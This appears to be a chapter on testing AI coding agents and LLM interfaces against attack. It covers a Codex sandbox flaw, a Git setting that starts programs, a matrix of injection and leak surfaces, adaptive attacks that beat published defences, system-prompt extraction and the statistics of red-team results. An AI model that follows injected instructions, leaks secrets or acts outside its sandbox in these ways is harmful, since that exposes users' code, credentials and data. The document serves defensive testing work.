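Codex once used the model's output to set the boundary of its sandbox. The model specifies a working folder for each command. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could let commands write anywhere in that folder, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started Codex. If the developer started Codex in the weather widget's folder and the model specified the folder above it, the agent could change every other project there as well. The flaw was rated 8.6 out of 10 for severity. It did not affect the separate block on network access.

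GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) describes the fix, which OpenAI released in version 0.39.0. Codex now converts the path to a standard form and validates the boundary before it applies the sandbox. The conversion matters because one folder can have several paths, including ones that follow links or go back up the folder tree.

### Permissions, and when isolation starts

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs for its task. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in manual mode starts with permission to read, and asks before it edits files or runs commands that can modify the system. It runs a built-in list of read-only commands, including `git status`, without asking. The GitSpawn flaws show that whether a command is read-only can depend on settings. A hostile `core.fsmonitor` setting in Git can make `git status` start any program, so running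 it without asking is safe only as long as Claude Code blanks that setting.

According to the same documentation, Claude Code asks before running a command that it can't fully analyse, even if the user has already allowed part of that command. This is a sensible default, but each extra question makes a busy developer more likely to approve without reading. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox without asking, which gives developers a reason to use one.

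A sandbox protects only against what starts inside it. In Codex, OpenAI's software collected the Git information outside the sandbox before confining the model's commands to it. The sandbox has to be set up first, and everything that touches the project has to run in it, including the agent's start-up checks, plugin downloads and MCP servers. Files that leave the sandbox have to be treated with as much suspicion as files that enter it, because a program outside may later load them as settings.

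Isolation also has to cover credentials. An agent in a sealed environment can still do damage if the developer has copied in a password for the live website. But an agent with no credentials can't publish the finished widget, and one with no network access can't download the packages that many projects need to run. A developer can let the agent write and test the code in an environment without credentials, then check the changes and publish them separately. This takes longer, and it still depends on someone noticing a hostile change among the legitimate ones.

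## Testing the whole interface

A travel site that confines its coding agent to a sandbox still needs to test whether the sandbox works and whether an attacker can reach the assistant some other way. Its test plan needs to cover the whole interface. The plan can be a simple matrix, with a row for each thing an attacker can write or read and a column for each kind of harm.

### A test matrix for the weather assistant

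Each harm needs its own pass criterion, because a judge that checks for harmful text won't detect a leaked code or a program that has started running.

| Harm | The system passes if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden output | No part of the response contains material the provider prohibits | A judge reads the text, function arguments and structured fields, and people recheck a sample |
| Leaked secret | The attacker can't find a planted random code, or the model's width, except by guessing | The tester plants a new code for each run and asks the attacker for it at the end |
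| Wrong verdict | An edit that preserves a program's behaviour doesn't change the reviewer's verdict | The tester compares the verdicts before and after the edit |
| Executed command | A harmless marker program never starts without approval | The tester logs every program that starts on the machine |
| Lost service | Each request stays within a fixed cost, and other customers still get answers | The tester reads the bill and sends ordinary requests during the attack |

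In the matrix below, C is a customer of the provider or the travel site, O is an outsider who plants text or files, and T is a co-tenant on the same servers. Each letter marks an attack that researchers have described, and each column's pass criterion applies to the attacks in it. A dash does not mean that a cell is safe.

| Field or returned value | Forbidden output | Leaked secret | Wrong verdict | Executed command | Lost service |
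|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User message | C | C | — | C | C |
| Earlier turns and prefill | C | C | — | — | — |
| Function definitions | C | — | — | — | C |
| Tool results and web pages | C | O | — | O | O |
| Output schema | C | — | — | — | — |
| Logit bias and token probabilities | — | C | — | — | — |
| Fine-tuning data | C | — | — | — | — |
| Encrypted reasoning | C | O | — | O | — |
| Project code, comments and settings | — | O | O | O | O |
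| Prompt embeddings | — | — | — | C | C |
| Response times and cached-token counts | — | T | — | — | — |

An ordinary jailbreak benchmark covers one of the 25 cells marked with a letter, the one at the top left. Tests for the other 24 each need the same two controls: the request without the attack, and harmless requests that use the same feature. Without the harmless requests, a system that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

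If a provider has switched a feature off, the tester only has to send a request that uses it and check for an error. They need to do this on every endpoint, since Gemini 3 accepted prefills through one endpoint after Google had blocked them on another.

The length of a conversation affects how often attacks succeed, even when none of the conversation is forged. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compares single-message attacks with attacks spread over several turns. The success rates differed by as much as 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Nova Lite. Cisco sells AI security products, but differences in both directions don't obviously help it sell them.

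### Features that matter only together

Testing each part of the interface separately can miss attacks that need two parts together. DictAttack needs both the prompt and the schema, and in Brůna and colleagues' experiment, injected reasoning helped only when used with a prefix.

Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Ten features that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Software testers often settle for testing every pair of features. With ten features, six well-chosen combinations are enough to test every pair with both on, both off, and each on without the other.

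Pairwise testing can miss an attack that needs three features at once, so a tester would add any such combination already known. The six settings only control which features are available, so someone still has to write an attack that uses them.

### Same behaviour, same verdict

The "wrong verdict" column is hard to test because scoring a code reviewer normally requires knowing the right answer for every program, and working that out by hand is slow and error-prone. Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing two of the system's answers with each other. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still check that the program gives the same result for 1 and for π − 1.

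For a reviewer D, a program P and a behaviour-preserving edit T, the requirement is

D(T(P)) = D(P)

If the reviewer reports the missing bounds check in the rainfall program, it should still report it after `hour` becomes `valid_hour`.

A reviewer that flags every program meets this requirement, and so does one that misses the flaw both times. The test therefore needs a second pair of programs that should get different verdicts, such as the original and a version with a working check on `hour`.

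The same idea applies to other columns. For example, moving a harmful request from the user message into a function argument shouldn't affect whether the model refuses it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have failed that test badly, since Liu and colleagues' attack worked on it only through functions.

Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of code models, published between 2019 and September 2024, and counted 121 different edits. The table shows how many studies used some of the main kinds of edit.

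| Kind of edit | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Renaming variables and functions | 86.5% |
| Adding code that never runs | 64.5% |
| Changing the control flow, such as the type of loop | 58% |
| Changing comments | 6% or 9% (the review gives both) |
| Replacing library functions with equivalents | 6% |

Researchers had hardly tested comments, yet false comments later fooled every detector in *ALIBI*. The studies' tasks were also a poor match for security. Recognising duplicate code and suggesting function names each appeared in 29% of the studies, compared with 13.5% for vulnerability detection and 2% for malware detection.

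The review is also limited by its age. Fifteen of the studies tested CodeBERT, a small model that represents code but doesn't write it, and only five tested a GPT model. The most common method applied a fixed or random set of edits without using the model's answers to choose the next edit. Asgari and colleagues recommend more work on code generation and repair, and want researchers to report how often the edited code compiles, how many queries an attack used and how uncertain the results are.

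### What a clean result still allows

Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks in one cell and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would produce it 5% of the time. For n tests,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. A score of 0 out of 100 is therefore consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers have long used it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

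*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety benchmarks. If none of AdvBench's 520 requests succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. Whether that is low enough depends on how rare the harm is.

| True success rate | Chance that 520 tests find nothing | Tests needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
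| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

Kaur argues against dismissing benchmarks entirely. If a weakness causes failures at a rate of 1%, a clean score on AdvBench is strong evidence that the model doesn't have it. But at a rate of 0.01%, even a model with the weakness would nearly always get a clean score.

Tests are rarely independent, which makes matters worse. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, so the prompts tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction,

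effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how closely their results agree. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten with ρ = 0.1, they would be worth about 274 independent ones, and the rule of three would give 1.1% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, and recommends a statistical model of the families for the final figure.

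In a matrix with many cells, some can come out clean by chance. If all 25 marked cells had a true failure rate of 3%, about one would still come out clean after 100 tests each. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) deals with this situation, where many kinds of failure are possible and some haven't appeared yet. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of cells. The limit for each clean cell becomes ln(25/0.05)/n, or about 6.2/n, so the tester needs roughly twice as many tests per cell to make the same claim about all the cells at once.

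### Attackers who adapt to the defence

All these limits apply only to the kind of attack in the test. A real attacker can study the defence and try something else.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, choosing a method to suit each one. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose candidate inputs, score them against the defended system, keep the best, and use the results to propose more. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero for most of them.

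| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 2% | 96% |

Circuit Breakers, the training method that partly protected Llama-3-8B against hostile schemas, failed every time. PIGuard, a separate detector, was the best filter but let through 71% of attacks.

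An attack's success also depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence. The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a different, hidden request, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool call. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about it and 95% of the time when the attacker had a full description. A sensible test assumes the attacker has that description, because defences eventually become public.

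As a group, people still did better than software. More than 500 entered a competition to break the defences, and together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search. But hundreds of people come up with many more ideas than one program, so this doesn't mean that a typical person would have beaten it.

A year later, in autumn 2026, human testers' attacks from a public competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They built an attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and a list of the best attempts so far. In each of their 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the model carry out an irrelevant but harmless tool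 call, such as logging someone's blood pressure while the user was booking a tutor. Because the call was harmless, a model couldn't resist the attack by spotting harm and had to tell instructions from data.

The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, up to 320 attempts |
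|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

The Gemini 4 Argon row shows how the rule of three can mislead. The weaker attacker failed in all 100 scenarios, which by that rule would suggest a success rate of at most 3%. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios with the same number of attempts, and in 34 with about twice as many.

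Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, so these figures overstate the risk to users of the finished product. In a smaller test with those defences on, a different version of their attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

Adaptive attacks also change what counts as one test. Kaur counts 100 probes as a single trial when an expert bases each one on the last answer. Five failed campaigns would still be consistent with a success rate of 45%. But a campaign can provide far more evidence than a fixed prompt. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. To measure those percentages, the tester has to run the same campaign on models known to be vulnerable and on acceptable ones. Kaur finds that developers hardly ever report the success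 rate on known vulnerable models.

### Breadth as well as strength

An attacker that learns which techniques work tends to repeat them. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, measured this by sorting successful injections into 34 techniques, such as false claims of authority, forged message boundaries and switching to another language. One attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 84% of scenarios on the open model Qwen3.6-35B but used only 21 of the techniques. The AutoPI attacker, in its broadest setting, succeeded in 43% and used 31.

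Developers often train the next model on the successful attacks, so a narrow set of attacks leaves gaps in its training. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. Training early versions to recognise injections in tool results (the fourth row of the matrix) made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that the user had pasted (the first row).

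They also cite Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use forged conversation turns. The first attacker could also have used forged turns, but apparently didn't try them hard enough. Testers who want to know about one row therefore have to target it specifically.

A successful attack can be reused as a test with little effort. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning discoveries from open-ended attacks into fixed tests that run again after every change. These tests would catch a returning flaw like the Git problem in Claude Code. They provide little information about new attacks, so they can't replace open-ended testing.

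### The case for checking only the output

A serious objection to all this work is that the developer might be able to test one output filter instead of 25 cells. A good enough filter could catch a harmful answer however the attacker got it, as it might with hostile schemas.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a system prompt and had an AI attacker try to extract them, sending ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds. Every defence without an output filter eventually failed. Placing security rules at both ends of the prompt allowed only trivial leaks in the first 25 rounds, but the attacker got nearly everything in round 277. A filter that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt prevented all leaks across 15,000 attacks.

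The count of zero leaks is less impressive than it looks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact matches with the prompt, so both would have missed a secret that was encoded or paraphrased. The 15,000 attacks also came from six adaptive campaigns, and by Kaur's count, zero successes in six campaigns is consistent with a success rate of up to 39%. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing and that the paper recommends. Their main argument is still good, because an attacker's wording can't change how a simple program compares two strings.

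Any system should include a filter for forbidden output. It would probably stop many of the attacks that use schemas, prefills and invented functions, although none of the main studies of those attacks measured the effect of a separate filter. Nasr and colleagues found that language-model filters can be evaded, but the filters they tested mostly screened for injected instructions, so the evidence about filters for harmful answers is indirect.

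A filter and a resistant model also support each other. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 2020 result on systems that fail only when several components fail together. Suppose the assistant's discount code leaks only if the model writes it and the filter misses it. If the model passes 100 independent tests and the filter passes 200, the leak rate for the whole system is at most about 3/300, or 1%. This bound holds even if the same attacks tend to beat both, provided the tests resemble the attacks the system will face.

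In other columns, the filter has nothing to recognise:

- **Stolen weights.** The customer collects ordinary tokens and probabilities and does the algebra at home.
- **Cache timing.** The secret is in how fast the answer arrives, whatever the answer contains.
- **Wrong verdicts.** "No vulnerability found" is a normal thing for a reviewer to write.
- **Commands that run before the model does.** A hostile Git setting has already started its program by the time there is any output to read.
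- **Crashed servers.** There may be no output at all.

When the model issues the command, software can check the action instead of the text. Deep and colleagues' filter applies the same principle at a different point. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on one defence of this kind succeeded 4.2% of the time before the attacker adapted and 2.6% after. These results are preliminary (n = 3), so the difference is not evidence that adapting made the attacks less effective, but the success rate did not jump to 90% either.

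Damianakis and Psounis replayed 351 successful injections against three such defences, and between 2.6% and 8.3% still worked. These injections hadn't been adapted to the defences, so adapted ones could work more often. The defences also caused a large drop in the agents' success on ordinary tasks, of 18 to 32 percentage points.

### What a full matrix costs

The objection about money is harder to answer for a small company. The travel site would need 25 × 299 = 7,475 runs to rule out a 1% rate in each of the 25 cells, without the correction for many cells. If it gave each cell 100 scenarios and used the full budget of Kurakin and colleagues' attacker, it could need 25 × 100 × 320 = 800,000 runs.

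A large provider can afford to test the whole interface. AutoPI's broadest run made 305,400 calls to Qwen3.6-35B and took about 96 GPU hours. A small developer can skip features it doesn't offer and rely on the provider to test things like schema enforcement and cache separation. It still has to test its own tools, its database permissions and any agent that opens other people's code, because nobody else can. This division works only if the provider publishes what it tested.

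### What guidance asks for and what developers report

The main public catalogues help testers choose the rows and columns of the matrix. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals and abilities. MITRE ATLAS lists the techniques attackers use. OWASP's list of risks has put prompt injection first in every edition since 2023. Its 2025 edition also covers leaked system prompts, unsafe handling of output and uncontrolled use of resources. These three risks closely match three columns of the matrix.

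None of the three is a complete test plan. Damianakis and Psounis point out that they all sort prompt injections by threat model, means of delivery or goal. NIST also lists techniques for direct attacks, but its categories overlap, so a tester can't use them to calculate a test's coverage.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and a voluntary code of practice helps them show that they comply. But the Act doesn't list the API features they have to test.

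Developers' own reports now cover some of these features. In its summary of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports "minor regressions in prefill and harmful-system-prompt susceptibility" compared with Sonnet 4.6, which is the kind of finding the matrix is meant to produce. Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, automated influence campaigns and prompt injection. It found the model to be its most robust so far on an outside benchmark of indirect injections.

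Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon describes an automated attacker that earns a reward for finding new techniques but not for rewording old ones. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the report doesn't list those techniques or give the number that the attacker covered. An outside developer therefore can't tell which parts of the interface the search reached.

Safety documents often omit even basic numbers. In a preliminary review of nine such documents for leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and cases tested. It came from the model card for Claude 2, an old model, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users receive single answers, so the card can't be used to calculate how often they would receive a harmful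 one.

Kaur's proposed template would require developers to state what counts as one trial, how many trials they ran, how many attacks succeeded and how often the same procedure works on a model known to be vulnerable. Developers would normally have the first three already, but would have to run the attack on a second model to get the fourth. For the numbers to be useful for a whole interface, a report would also have to state which API features and guardrails were on.
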